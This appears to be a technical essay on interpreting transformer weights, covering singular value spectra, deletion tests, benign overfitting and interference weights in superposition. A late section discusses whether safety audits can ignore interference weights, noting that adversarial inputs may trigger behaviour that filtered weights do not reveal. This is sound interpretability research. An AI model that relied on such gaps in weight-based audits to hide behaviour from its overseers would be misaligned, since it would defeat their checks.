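A query-key matrix needs a different baseline, because it is a product of two matrices and the size of the head limits its rank. *Singular Value Structure of Transformer Attention Heads*, a blog post, compares trained heads with such a baseline and uses simulations to make the comparison more rigorous.

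The Marchenko–Pastur law also assumes that the starting weights were independent random numbers. Bu and colleagues start from 0.1 times the identity, so the singular values of their remainder are all equal. That remainder would fail the test even though training added nothing to it.

### Learned terms that leave no outlier

Suppose training adds a single concept term of strength $\theta$ to a random matrix. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2009), in *The eigenvalues and eigenvectors of finite, low rank perturbations*, prove that such an addition shifts the extreme eigenvalues only if it exceeds a critical threshold. *The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations* (2011) gives the corresponding result for the singular values of rectangular matrices. For independent Gaussian entries, the threshold is

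$$\theta_c = \sigma\,(nm)^{1/4} .$$

In a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix with $\sigma = 0.03$, a term needs a strength above about 0.95 to produce an outlier singular value. A term of strength 2 produces one at 2.45, above the noise edge at 1.90. A term of strength 0.5 produces none, and a hundred such terms would add only about 3% to the squared norm.

An analyst who knows the directions can find the weaker term easily. From noise alone, the coefficient of a fixed concept pair has a standard deviation of 0.03, so a coefficient of 0.5 is nearly 17 standard deviations from zero. A random-looking spectrum is therefore weak evidence that a concept is absent if the analyst can test for it directly.

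### BERT, Pythia and Llama

*Small Singular Values Matter* applies the test to pretrained BERT, the 410-million-parameter Pythia and Llama 3.1 8B. The query, key and value matrices have singular values well above the upper edge, while those of the attention-output matrices mostly stay within the edges. Some matrices also depart from the law at the lower end, including Llama's key and value matrices and several matrices in the hidden layers.

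The authors then checked whether these departures have anything to do with the data. They computed the covariance matrix of the vectors entering a layer, whose eigenvectors are the directions along which the inputs vary independently. For each input direction $v_k$ of the weight matrix, they took the largest dot product with any of these eigenvectors $f_j$:

$$O_k = \max_j\, v_k^\top f_j$$

In one of BERT's hidden layers, the overlap exceeded 0.5 at both ends of the spectrum and was much lower in between. Random directions in 768 dimensions would give roughly 0.12. In the middle Pythia block studied most closely, the attention-output matrix showed no notable overlap, but in a later block that matrix did show overlap at its largest singular values.

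In saved checkpoints of Pythia, the large singular directions of every type of matrix overlapped with the data after 1,000 training steps. The attention-output matrix in the middle block later lost its overlap. In the hidden layers, the directions with small singular values began to overlap with the data only late in training. A matrix that looks untrained at the end may therefore have learned earlier in training.

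### Removing groups of singular values

To see which parts of the spectrum matter, researchers ranked each matrix's singular values and divided them into ten equal groups. They then set one group to zero in all matrices of a given type and measured Pythia's perplexity (the exponential of its loss) on text from books.

Removing the largest tenth of the singular values did the most damage in every type of matrix. In the query, key and value matrices, removing smaller values did steadily less damage. In the hidden layers, however, removing the smallest tenth did more damage than removing some of the middle tenths. A small singular value can still matter if the inputs are large along its direction, which fits the overlap with the data.

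Earlier work had disagreed about the importance of small singular values. In 2022, Hsu and colleagues found small components essential. In 2023, Sharma, Ash and Misra found that removing small singular components from selected layers, a method called LASER, could improve a language model's performance on some tasks.

*Small Singular Values Matter* explains the disagreement by the order of the steps. Its authors fine-tuned BERT on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, and compared two procedures:

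| Part removed from all matrices except the embeddings | Remove, then fine-tune | Fine-tune, then remove |
|---|---|---|
| Largest tenth | Accuracy falls significantly | Accuracy falls to nearly random guessing |
| Smallest tenth | Accuracy stays within the error bars of five runs | Accuracy falls sharply |

The final version of *Small Singular Values Matter* reports that the smallest tenth of singular values can be the third most influential of the ten groups after fine-tuning. Hsu and colleagues fine-tuned before compressing, while Sharma, Ash and Misra tested their reduced models without further fine-tuning. *Small Singular Values Matter* also suggests that small components may store the results of alignment training, which can lower scores on some tasks, so removing those components raises the scores. It does not test this on an aligned model.

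In the first procedure, fine-tuning comes after the damage and can repair it, so the unchanged accuracy doesn't prove that the small components contributed nothing to accuracy before the damage.

*RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025) also complicates the idea that fine-tuning acts mainly at the small end of the spectrum. Fine-tuning changed singular values by at most 0.005, the changes were not concentrated at either end, and restoring the original values barely affected performance. Both results could be right if fine-tuning mainly changes the singular vectors, because setting a singular value to zero also removes its vectors, while restoring its original value leaves the fine-tuned vectors in place.

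### Why a random-looking matrix may not be idle

The Marchenko–Pastur test uses only the singular values. One could take a purely random matrix and rotate its input directions until the one with the largest singular value lined up with [italian]. The singular values would stay the same, but the matrix would now respond most strongly to Italian words.

Even a random matrix can be indispensable, because training fits the later layers to its output. The appendix of *Small Singular Values Matter* compares two image classifiers with five layers of weights, one fully trained and one with its first two layers frozen at their random starting values. The partly frozen network reached 46% accuracy, compared with 53.5% for the fully trained one.

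They then removed singular values from the first two layers until the sum of those values had fallen by 80%. The fully trained network was still 50% accurate, but the partly frozen one did no better than random guessing. The frozen layers contained nothing learned, yet the rest of the network depended on their details. A matrix can therefore be "noise" in origin and still affect how well the network performs.

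### Memorised labels that look random

Memorisation also produces components that look random. In an earlier paper, *Boundary between noise and information applied to filtering neural network weight matrices* (2022), Staats, Thamm and Rosenow studied image classifiers trained with some deliberately wrong labels. They tested whether the entries of each singular vector followed the bell curve expected for a random direction. In a network trained on correct labels, only about 14% of the vectors in the first hidden layer clearly failed this test, and all of those had large singular values.

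To fit the wrong labels, the network needed additional, intermediate singular values, whose vectors looked random. In one layer of a network trained on correct labels, Staats and colleagues could remove about 90% of the singular values before training accuracy dropped sharply. When the labels were entirely random, they could remove only about 30%.

Removing the small and intermediate values and shrinking the large ones improved accuracy on new images by up to 6%. This didn't help networks that had continued training long after fitting every example. The paper concludes that the rule and the memorised labels had become mixed in the spectrum, with no clear boundary between them.

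### When the signal outgrows the noise

Learning theory explains when memorisation does harm. *Unveil Benign Overfitting for Transformer in Vision* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) analyses a small vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. In the paper's artificial data, one patch of each image contains a fixed signal vector, either $\mu_+$ or $\mu_-$ depending on the image's class. The other patches are Gaussian noise orthogonal to both signals. The model has one attention layer and a fixed linear output, and starts from random weights.

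The proof tracks separate coefficients for what the value matrix learns:

- $\gamma_+$ and $\gamma_-$ measure how much the response to each signal has grown.
- $\rho_{n,i}$ measures how much the response to noise patch $i$ of training image $n$ has grown.

Every image of a class contains the same signal, so about $N/2$ of the $N$ training images push on the same $\gamma$. A noise patch occurs in only one image, which pushes on its $\rho$ alone. If attention is spread evenly, the sizes of the updates are roughly

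$$\Delta\gamma \propto \frac1N\cdot\frac N2\,\|\mu\|^2, \qquad \Delta\rho \propto \frac1N\,\sigma_p^2 d ,$$

where $\sigma_p\sqrt d$ is the typical length of a noise patch. Apart from constants, their ratio is

$$N\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^2, \qquad \mathrm{SNR} = \frac{\|\mu\|}{\sigma_p\sqrt d} .$$

More data can make up for a weak signal. If the noise is three times as long as the signal, the squared signal-to-noise ratio is 1/9. Multiplying this by the number of images gives 1 for nine images and 100 for 900.

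Small advantages also grow. When the value matrix responds more strongly to the signal, attention shifts towards the signal patch, which helps the model learn the signal faster.

Jiang and colleagues prove that if $N\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^2$ is at least of constant order, the trained model has almost no loss on new images. If its inverse is at least of constant order, the model reaches the same low training loss but performs badly on new images. In that case, the noise coefficients account for the model's success on its training data. The noise vectors are all orthogonal to the two signals, so a decomposition along the signal directions would put the noise terms in the remainder.

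In simulations with 2 to 20 training images, the boundary was near $N\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^2 = 1000$. This looks far from constant order because one noise patch in each image was 20 times as strong as the others, and the paper's ratio uses the weaker ones. Measured against the strong patch, the boundary is at 2.5. The proof relies on this uneven noise, which the paper lists as a limitation. A similar transition appeared with a larger model and handwritten digits surrounded by noise.

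### Single-head attention with wrong labels

Magen, Shang and colleagues (2024), in *Benign Overfitting in Single-Head Attention*, object that Jiang and colleagues' data has no wrong labels, so fitting every training example doesn't conflict with learning the rule. They study a simpler model, in which one vector $p$ controls attention and another, $v$, produces the answer, and train it on data where a small fraction $\eta$ of the labels is wrong.

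After the first training step, the weights are an explicit sum of two signal terms and one memorised term per training example:

$$v = \lambda_1\mu_1 + \lambda_2\mu_2 + \sum_{i=1}^n y_i\,\theta_i\sum_\tau \xi_{i,\tau}$$

Here $y_i$ is the label, which is 1 or −1, and the $\xi_{i,\tau}$ are the noise tokens of example $i$. The settings of one of the paper's simulations show how differently the terms behave. It has 200 examples, 40,000 dimensions, one signal token of length 30 and one noise token per example, and 5% wrong labels. After the first step, before attention averages the two tokens, the formulas give these contributions to the output:

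| Contribution | Approximate size |
|---|---|
| Signal term, on any example | 2.5 |
| Memorised term, on its own training example | 1.25 |
| All memorised terms together, on a new example | 0.09 |

Each memorised term makes up only about 0.2% of the squared norm of $v$, but on its own example it contributes half as much as the signal. On new examples the terms almost cancel, so testing only on new examples would make them look like harmless noise.

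At this point the model's predictions still disagree with the incorrect training labels, since 1.25 cannot outweigh 2.5. In the second step, the memorised terms of the wrongly labelled examples grow faster, and attention shifts to their noise tokens. For correctly labelled examples, attention goes to the signal. The model now fits every training label and still classifies new examples almost perfectly, a combination known as *benign overfitting*.

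Magen and colleagues prove that a signal-to-noise ratio of order $1/\sqrt n$ is enough for this. They also study the solution that separates the training examples by the widest margin for a given size of weights, where a much smaller ratio leads to an error of at least 1/16 on correctly labelled new data. The condition is the same as for the vision transformer, since $\mathrm{SNR} \ge c/\sqrt n$ means that $n\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^2 \ge c^2$. In their simulations, the boundary was at about 2.1.

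The same quantity can have a different meaning when only attention is trained. Sakamoto and Sato (2025), in *Benign Overfitting in Token Selection of Attention Mechanism*, fix the output vector so that it already reads the class signal. Attention then only has to select a suitable token. Their simulations use 20 training examples with 20% wrong labels:

| $n\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^2$ | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Outcome |
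|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100% | 87% | Harmful overfitting |
| 4 | 100% | 100% | Benign overfitting |
| 200 | 80% | 100% | Wrong labels ignored |

In their theorem, the model ignores wrong labels if $n\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^2$ is large. If it is small, the model memorises them but can still generalise, as long as the signal isn't too weak for the number of dimensions. Generalising then takes time proportional to $\exp\!\big(1/(n\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^2)\big)$ and happens long after the model has fitted the training data. A model that seems to have memorised its examples at one checkpoint may therefore learn the general rule with further training.

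Sakamoto and Sato also retrained only the last attention layer of pretrained models, using data with 10% wrong labels. On a news classification task, the training loss was close to zero throughout, while test accuracy fell from 83.6% with 20 examples to 77.6% with 1,000. On handwritten digits, test accuracy rose from 88.5% to 91.4%. Attention weights in a full-sized model can therefore memorise wrong labels, whether or not this harms the model's predictions.

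### Deleting the remainder

The most direct test is to delete the remainder, measure the loss, then restore it and delete the concept part. For attention scores, this doesn't require any new weights. If $M$ is the query-key matrix and $P_\perp$ removes the listed concepts from a vector, the score without the remainder is

$$s_{ij} - (P_\perp x_j)^\top M\,(P_\perp x_i) .$$

Subtracting $(Px_j)^\top M\,(Px_i)$ instead deletes the concept part. With rotary position encoding, $M$ is the matrix for the distance between the two tokens. Both tests leave the mixed terms in place, so those terms need a third test.

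In the trained head from the 2024 model of Bu and colleagues, the remainder made up 87% of the squared norm of the query matrix. Deleting it would change a typical score by only about 0.00003, because the only input it acts on in the simulation's settings is faint noise. Deleting the contrast terms would reduce attention to the correct examples from over 99.9% to 50%.

In a real model, the results can be harder to interpret:

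| Remainder deleted | Concept part deleted | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Loss unchanged | Loss rises | The listed concepts, with the mixed terms, are enough on these texts |
| Loss rises | Loss unchanged | The list misses what the head uses |
| Loss rises | Loss rises | The model needs both parts |
| Loss unchanged | Loss unchanged | The head is idle on these texts, or something else can replace either part |
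| Loss falls | Any result | The remainder does harm on these texts |

If the loss rises on training texts but not on fresh ones from the same source, the remainder contains memorised examples. If it rises on both, either the remainder contains something of general use, or the rest of the model has adapted to a random component, as in the partly frozen image classifier. Comparing the remainder with its saved starting value can help separate these two cases. Replacing it with another random matrix that has the same singular values does not, because that would damage the model in either case.

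#### Deletion by singular value

The largest recent deletion tests split matrices by singular value instead of by concept. In *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention*, Dewage, Pensky and colleagues (2026) used a Marchenko–Pastur threshold to divide the singular values of attention matrices in several language models into large "outliers" and a "bulk" of smaller values. They deleted either all the outliers or a random part of the bulk, and tested the models on sentence completion (HellaSwag), exam questions (MMLU) and everyday physical reasoning (PIQA). Random guessing would score 25%, 25% and 50% on these tests, respectively.

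| Model and deletion | HellaSwag | MMLU | PIQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, original | 81.4% | 62.7% | 82.3% |
| All outliers | 25.6% | 26.9% | 50.8% |
| LLaMA-2-7B, original | 76.0% | 45.8% | 79.0% |
| 55% of the bulk | 71.0% | 32.9% | 75.2% |
| LLaMA-3-8B, original | 82.1% | 66.0% | 81.2% |
| 57% of the bulk, output matrices only | 78.9% | 60.6% | 79.7% |
| 27% of the bulk, value matrices only | 64.9% | 25.4% | 77.9% |

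The outliers clearly matter, but the comparison exaggerates the difference between the two deletions. No model was tested with both across all its attention matrices. The outliers also contain most of the squared norm, about 88% in Mistral's query matrices, so deleting an equal number of smaller values removes far less of it.

The threshold is also too low for a test of randomness. Dewage and colleagues estimate the noise level by dividing the median squared singular value by $1+\gamma$, where $\gamma$ is the ratio of the matrix's longer side to its shorter side. For a square matrix, the usual formula for the upper edge then sets the threshold for squared singular values at twice their median. About 31% of the singular values of a purely random square matrix would exceed this threshold, and they would account for 72% of the matrix's squared norm. In Mistral's query matrices, 37% of the singular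 values exceed it, so many of these outliers may not be signs of learning.

Deleting the bulk gives stronger evidence that it matters. In LLaMA-3's value matrices, removing 7,013 bulk singular values reduced exam performance to chance, although those values made up only about 15% of the matrices' squared norm. The authors conclude that the bulk is "not purely noise". They note that trained matrices often have more large singular values than the law allows in its simple picture of a random bulk plus a few outliers. *Pruning Deep Neural Networks via the Marchenko–Pastur Distribution* (2026) uses the same picture to decide how much of a vision transformer to remove, but describes it as a modelling device rather than a claim about trained weights.

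#### Which tasks to measure

A single average can hide such damage. After the deletion in LLaMA-3's value matrices, physical reasoning fell by only 3 points, while exam performance collapsed. Someone who had tested only physical reasoning might have concluded that the deleted part was noise.

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, found a similar pattern when they instead split weights into components ranked by curvature, which measures how sharply the loss rises when a weight changes. A component that matters for only a few texts has low curvature on average. Removing low-curvature components greatly reduced the recitation of memorised text. It also consistently harmed arithmetic and factual recall, while logical reasoning and answering from a supplied text held up.

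A useful deletion test covers several tasks, including ones that depend on rare facts. It also includes a control, in which the analyst deletes a random part of the matrix with the same squared norm as the remainder. If deleting the remainder does more damage than the control, the analyst can then delete the remainder's singular directions one at a time. The analyst may be able to work out which concept is missing from the list by reading the texts on which the predictions change most.

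## Large connections between concepts that do no useful work

The concept part of a decomposition can also be misleading, because a matrix can have a large coefficient between two recognisable concepts even when the model would predict just as well, or better, without that connection. Overlap between concept directions creates such connections, and some overlap is unavoidable when a model has more concepts than dimensions.

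### Three concepts in two dimensions

Suppose a layer only has to pass on three concepts unchanged, but has to send them through a two-dimensional stream. Ideally, each concept would connect to itself with a weight of 1 and to the other two with a weight of 0. The layer writes the concepts into the stream with a matrix $W_{\text{down}}$ and reads them out with a matrix $W_{\text{up}}$, so the connections are the entries of

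$$U = W_{\text{up}} W_{\text{down}} .$$

The connections between concepts are virtual weights, which the model doesn't store. A matrix product that passes through two dimensions has rank at most 2, but the ideal table has rank 3, so some connections must be wrong however well training goes.

The most even arrangement puts the three directions 120 degrees apart. If the layer reads and writes along the same directions, the table is

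$$U = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.5 & -0.5 \\ -0.5 & 1 & -0.5 \\ -0.5 & -0.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix} .$$

Six of the nine connections are unwanted, but whether they matter depends on the input. In this example, the layer ends with a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. If only concept 1 is present, the outputs are 1, 0 and 0, as they should be, and the unwanted weights have no effect. If concepts 1 and 2 are both present, the outputs are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so both concepts come through at half strength. Deleting the weight from concept 1 to concept 2 would then restore the second output to 1.

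The same weight in the same matrix is therefore harmless if the two concepts never occur together and harmful if they often do.

That deletion is possible only in an expanded copy of the model that has a separate number for every connection. Setting this one entry to zero gives a table of rank 3, and a pair of matrices connected through two dimensions can only produce tables of rank 2 or less.

### Two definitions of an interference weight

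Olah and colleagues call such connections interference weights. They study these weights in the toy network that Elhage and colleagues built to show superposition. Olah and colleagues reinterpret the network as a circuit that should copy each input to the matching output. Their basic version has 100 features in 20 dimensions, with each feature present 2% of the time. They stopped training early because this made the weights look more like those of a real language model.

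They offer two definitions:

- *By comparison with ideal weights.* Each observed weight is the sum of an ideal weight, which a model without the compression would have, and an interference part.
- *By effect on the loss.* Delete one virtual weight and measure how much the loss rises. A weight is real if the loss rises and interference if it stays the same or falls.

The definitions can disagree. If training shrinks the three directions above to minimise the total squared error in the table, the diagonal weights become 2/3 and the others −1/3. Each diagonal weight then contains interference of −1/3 when compared with the ideal, but counts as entirely real when judged by the loss, because removing it would increase the loss.

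Olah and colleagues suspect that compressed weights often aren't a sum of separable contributions from the circuits they implement, which is a deeper problem for comparing them with ideal weights. Suppose two features share a single dimension, pointing in opposite directions, and the model has to double both. A single weight of 2 doubles both features, whereas adding a separate contribution of 2 for each would give 4.

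Both definitions take a lot of compute to apply. A dictionary of ten million features has 100 trillion ordered pairs, and each pair would need either its own trained weight or its own deletion test.

The authors call the note "very preliminary" and ask readers to give all its claims low confidence.

### Comparing two seeds

Olah and colleagues compared each virtual weight in one toy network with the same weight in a second network trained from a different seed. The interference weights were unrelated between the two networks, but the real weights were clearly positive in both. After longer training, the real weights agreed perfectly. The interference weights became more regular but still didn't match.

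In a harder toy model, the network has to learn a sparse random table of connections among 128 features, using 16 dimensions. Here real and interference weights overlap in size, as they seem to in language models, so discarding the small weights doesn't separate the two kinds. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) reproduced this model and its comparison of two training runs in *Matryoshka Attribution*, but they had to freeze the compressing matrix to get the same behaviour reliably.

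The original note hints at a weakness in comparing seeds as a test for real language models. Olah and colleagues had trouble finding settings in which the comparison was informative. In some, both models learned the same arrangement of features, so their interference weights also matched. In others, the two models used very different weights. Even in the best settings they found, the comparison stopped working once training had converged.

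Training data can also make models agree. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, found that correlations in the data shape how features overlap, and that models trained on similar data develop similar interference. A connection that appears in two models may therefore be a side effect in both. Disagreement between seeds is better evidence, if the analyst has matched the features correctly.

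### Overlap that lowers the loss

Some overlap is also useful when concepts are correlated. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to compress and then recover lists of the words that appear in Wikipedia passages. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, the network had to represent each word along a direction in a space with far fewer dimensions.

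The networks gave overlapping directions to words that occur together, so "December" helped to reconstruct "Christmas". Suppose the direction for "Christmas" has a squared length of 0.7, so the word contributes only 0.7 to its own reading. An overlap of 0.3 with "December" raises the reading to 1 in passages that contain both words. Shorter directions mean smaller weights, and the networks relied on such overlaps more when they had very few dimensions or when training penalised large weights.

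The overlap of 0.3 looks like interference when listed in a table, but deleting it would raise the loss. According to *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (2026), researchers measure interference almost exclusively from the concept directions. Such measurements can't separate helpful overlap from harmful overlap, because the difference depends on the data.

### A small language model with every connection written out

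The toy networks have known features and a known task. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) looked for interference in a transformer trained on ordinary text. Their note, *Characterizing Interference Weights in a Tiny Language Model*, comes from the AI company Anthropic, like the earlier one.

Their model has one layer with four attention heads and 1,024 neurons, and its residual stream has 256 dimensions. It has no normalisation and no biases, so each path through it is a fixed product of matrices. Its vocabulary is 4,096 tokens and its maximum context length is 1,024 tokens. They replace the hidden layer with a transcoder that has 4,096 features, and add the transcoder's error back so that the expanded model gives exactly the original outputs.

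They then multiplied out every path. There are 5,120 possible inputs, counting tokens and positions, which gives the following numbers of virtual weights:

| Connection | Virtual weights |
|---|---|
| Inputs to output scores | 21.0 million |
| Inputs to transcoder features | 21.0 million |
| Transcoder features to output scores | 16.8 million |
| Inputs to output scores, through four heads | 83.9 million |
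| Inputs to transcoder features, through four heads | 83.9 million |
| Pairs of inputs in four query-key matrices | 104.9 million |

There are about 331 million virtual weights, compared with 2.9 million parameters in the original model. Their paths all pass through the 256 dimensions of the residual stream or the smaller space of a head, so training could not set the virtual weights independently.

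### Effectiveness and helpfulness

Turner and colleagues use the definition based on loss, but they measure two things for each weight. *Effectiveness* is how much the weight changes the model's predictions, for better or worse. *Helpfulness* is how much the loss rises, on average, when they delete the weight, so it is negative for a harmful weight.

To define effectiveness, let $a$ be the vector of amounts that a weight adds to the output scores, and $p$ the model's probabilities for the next token. Then

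$$\text{effectiveness} = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}_p(a)\big] ,$$

where the variance is over tokens, weighted by their probabilities. This approximates the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predictions with and without the weight. If a weight $w$ adds to the score of a single token, the formula becomes

$$\text{effectiveness} = \tfrac12\,w^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[s^2\,p_j(1-p_j)\big] .$$

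Here $s$ is the strength of the source, which is 1 when an input token is present and 0 otherwise, and $p_j$ is the probability of the target token.

Large weights can be ineffective because of the factor $p_j(1-p_j)$. Suppose a weight of 3 points to a token with a probability of 0.01%, and a weight of 1 points to a token with a probability of 30%. If their source tokens are equally common, the smaller weight is about 230 times as effective. Other paths have already made the first token very unlikely, so raising its score barely changes the prediction.

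For the same kind of weight, helpfulness also has an exact formula:

$$\text{helpfulness} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\log\!\big(1 - p_j(1 - e^{-sw})\big) + s\,w\,\mathbf{1}[\text{token } j \text{ comes next}]\Big] .$$

In the example with a weight of 1 and a probability of 30%, deleting the weight raises the loss by 0.79 when the target token comes next and lowers it by 0.21 when any other token does. The weight therefore lowers the average loss if the target comes next more than 21% of the time.

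Most weights help on some tokens and hurt on others, so finding out which effect is stronger takes a lot of text. The effectiveness estimates used about 537 million tokens, and the helpfulness estimates for each weight in the random samples used a billion.

### From "IN" to "utions"

The model can complete the neurotransmitter name ACETYLCHOLINE by predicting "E" after "IN". It predicts "E" because all three of its main paths give "E" a fairly high score, although each path scores another token higher. The top token is "Mrs" for the direct path from the input, "ely" for attention, and "ATION" for the hidden layer.

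The largest direct connection from the token "IN" is to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this connection changes a prediction, the prediction gets worse. If gradient descent could have adjusted the virtual weights separately, nothing would have pushed this one to be large. The connection is therefore a clear case of interference, and it doesn't depend on the transcoder, because both of its ends are tokens.

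The weight is about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN". "T" ranks first by effectiveness and "E" second, and the top entries are plausible capital-letter continuations.

#### When the largest weights are useful

One transcoder feature responds to Chinese text. Its largest weights raise the scores of the Chinese full stop and of the bytes that begin Chinese characters, and its strongest negative weights suppress tokens such as "European". These weights are helpful, and ranking them by effectiveness barely changes the list.

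Ranking weights by effectiveness works less well for a feature for the ends of words in European languages, especially French. The feature's largest weights connect it to tokens in Arabic script, and the ranking moves most of these down the list. But some harmful weights stay near the top, mixed in with the helpful ones, because a weight can change the predictions a lot in the wrong direction.

#### Position weights that cancel

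Another feature activates on line breaks in code, mostly in lists of declarations. Its largest positive inputs come from positions in the text, which suggests it detects where a token is. The weight from the line-break token is small, and the strongest negative weights come from other whitespace tokens.

However, position also reaches the feature through attention, and the two contributions almost cancel. When one rises by 1, the other falls by 0.993 on average. Their sum stays roughly constant and never supplies more than about 30% of the input the feature needs to become active.

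The useful information comes through attention to tokens such as "public", which indicate that the text is code. Line breaks and other whitespace get similar amounts of this input. The negative weights keep the feature off for the other whitespace tokens, so it activates only on line breaks. These weights ranked near the top by effectiveness. An analyst who read only the direct connections from inputs to features, sorted by size, would have described the feature wrongly.

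### How many connections the model needs

Turner and colleagues tested how many virtual weights the model can do without by removing them in order, starting with the least effective, and measuring the loss on new text. The loss is in nats, the unit for natural logarithms.

| Share removed | Virtual weights left | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 182 million | 0.0001 nats |
| 70% | 99 million | 0.011 nats |
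| 85% | 50 million | 0.070 nats |

A rise of 0.011 nats typically lowers the probability of the correct token by about 1%, while the whole model improves on random guessing by about 4.9 nats. Removing the smallest weights instead did much more damage at every level. But removing 70% still leaves 99 million weights, 34 times the number of parameters in the original model. Keeping only 1%, which is close to the original number, hurt performance badly.

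In a random sample of 7,765 weights, about 48% were helpful on average and 13% had no effect at all. Tens of percent of the weights were helpful by a margin that chance is unlikely to explain. This is a stronger result than the 48%, because measurement error would make about half of the weights look helpful even if every weight had an average effect of zero.

A small share of the sampled weights provides most of the benefit. The most helpful 2.4% accounted for 90% of the total helpfulness, and 13.6% accounted for 99%. However, that 2.4% is fewer than 200 weights, and the effect of deleting many weights together may differ from the sum of their individual effects. A much smaller description may still capture most of what the model does.

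Harmful weights hurt the model much less than helpful ones help it. In the random sample, the total harm was about 8% of the total help. In a separate sample that included more of the extremes, the most helpful weight in every family of connections had at least ten times the effect of any harmful one. This makes sense, because training puts more pressure on a harmful weight when its effect is large.

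### What the size of a coefficient is worth

A large coefficient is therefore weak evidence that a connection has a function. It describes what would happen if the two concepts occurred at the right strengths, but not how often they do, whether other paths cancel the effect, or whether the result improves the prediction. These all depend on the data, so measuring a connection's function requires running text through the model.

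The same applies to the query-key coefficients from earlier sections. Comparing them with a random matrix isn't enough to tell whether they have a function, because overlap can make a coefficient much larger than chance would without making it useful.

Deleting every virtual weight in turn is impractical for a large model, so researchers use statistics that need less computation. Expected residual attribution multiplies a virtual weight by the average strength of its source feature on tokens where the target feature is active. A variant counts tokens more heavily when the target is strongly active. Both remove connections between features that never occur together.

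They can also remove connections that matter. If one feature reliably switches another off, the two are never active together, so the statistic gives the connection a score of zero. Turner and colleagues avoid this by calculating what the target feature would have done without the weight.

### Whether safety researchers can ignore interference

If interference weights are a kind of noise, researchers who check a model for dangerous behaviour might leave them out and study only the real weights. Olah and colleagues lean towards this view. Interference weights don't improve the model's predictions, and most would disappear if training could adjust every virtual weight separately, so it would be surprising if training had built a harmful goal or skill out of them.

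But the authors also write that the claim needs serious scrutiny and that they are "not fully convinced of it". They think it is probably right, or at least that interference matters much less for alignment than real weights do. They add that whether anyone can understand a model from its weights as a whole may depend on the answer.

The main reason for doubt is a suspected link to adversarial examples, which are inputs with tiny changes that cause a model to make serious errors. Interference is usually small on ordinary inputs because few features are active and their effects partly cancel, but an attacker can choose changes whose effects add up.

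To see how much this helps, take 100 features spread evenly over 20 dimensions, with directions of length 1. The reading of one feature is the sum of all feature strengths, each multiplied by the overlap between its feature and the one being read. A small change to the inputs therefore moves the reading furthest when it is proportional to these overlaps, and it then has $\sqrt{100/20} \approx 2.2$ times the effect of an equally large change to that feature alone. With 1,000 times as many features as dimensions, the factor would be about 32.

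*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) tested the link in toy networks of this size. Networks with more superposition were generally easier to attack, except when features formed pairs of opposite directions. Training the networks on adversarial examples reduced superposition. A follow-up, *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026), found that this training makes toy networks drop features, particularly those with harmful overlaps.

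Stevinson and colleagues calculated the best attack on a small linear network using only the overlaps between its concept directions. Attacks found by a standard search matched this prediction with cosines of 0.92 to 0.97, compared with zero for random changes. The share of attacks that worked on two separately trained networks rose from 5% to 98% as their overlaps became more similar. They found the same kind of structure in attacks on image classifiers. They conclude that superposition is enough to make a model vulnerable, but that vulnerability can have other causes.

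The evidence from realistic models is less direct. Gorton and Lewis also studied ResNet18, an image classifier, but could not change its superposition or measure it directly. They showed only that sparse autoencoders reconstruct the robust versions more accurately, which suggests less superposition. None of these studies traces an attack on a language model to particular virtual weights.

Even so, because of the possible link, the weights a filter keeps can't support a claim that no input will trigger a particular behaviour, though they may describe normal behaviour well. Effectiveness and helpfulness are averages over ordinary text, and an attacker looks for inputs that ordinary text doesn't contain.

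### A better filter or a better basis

Turner and colleagues doubt that a better way of scoring weights would make their model much easier to read. Filtering by effectiveness already removes most of the weights that do nothing, and tens of percent of all the weights seem to be helpful. Any filter should keep those helpful weights, which leaves tens of millions of connections to interpret in a one-layer model.

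They suspect that the problem is the choice of units, or basis. Suppose the model has learned that tokens that end a word lead to tokens that begin a new one. With 1,000 tokens of each kind, this rule takes a million virtual weights between individual tokens, all of them helpful. With a direction for "ends a word" and another for "begins a word", it takes one. Some of the transcoder's features also respond to several unrelated things, and the attention heads probably do too, which gives other reasons to look for better units. (Another approach is to train models whose weights are mostly zero from the start.)

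Results from Arora and colleagues suggest that better filters could still help. They point out that deleting one weight at a time ignores how weights act together. Their method learns a ranking of the weights by keeping different numbers of them and adjusting the ranking to reduce the loss. In the toy model with 128 features, this clearly worked better than ranking by raw weight size or by either attribution statistic, and removing some of the interference reduced the loss below the full model's. They tested the method on interference only in the toy model, where the features and the ideal connections are known. In a language model, a learned filter would still have to keep all million weights of the word-ending rule unless someone first found the two directions that replace them.

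## Why one matrix does not fix the mechanism

A coefficient can be large, useful and correctly measured but still be of little help in understanding how the model reaches its answer, because it describes only one matrix, whose effect depends on the others.

### Two heads that cancel

Suppose a head's query-key matrix contains the term 5 · [italian][italian]$^\top$, and its product $W_O W_V$ maps [italian] to [food]. If an Italian token can attend to ten tokens, one of them Italian, 94% of its attention goes to the Italian one. The head then adds 0.94 · [food] to the stream.

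If the same layer had a second head with the same query-key matrix and the opposite $W_O W_V$, that head would subtract 0.94 of [food], and the two heads' outputs would cancel on any text. The first head's matrices are the same in the one-head model and the two-head model, but only the one-head model connects Italian words with food.

Deleting only one of the two heads would make it look important, as in the earlier example of two subcomponents that cancel.

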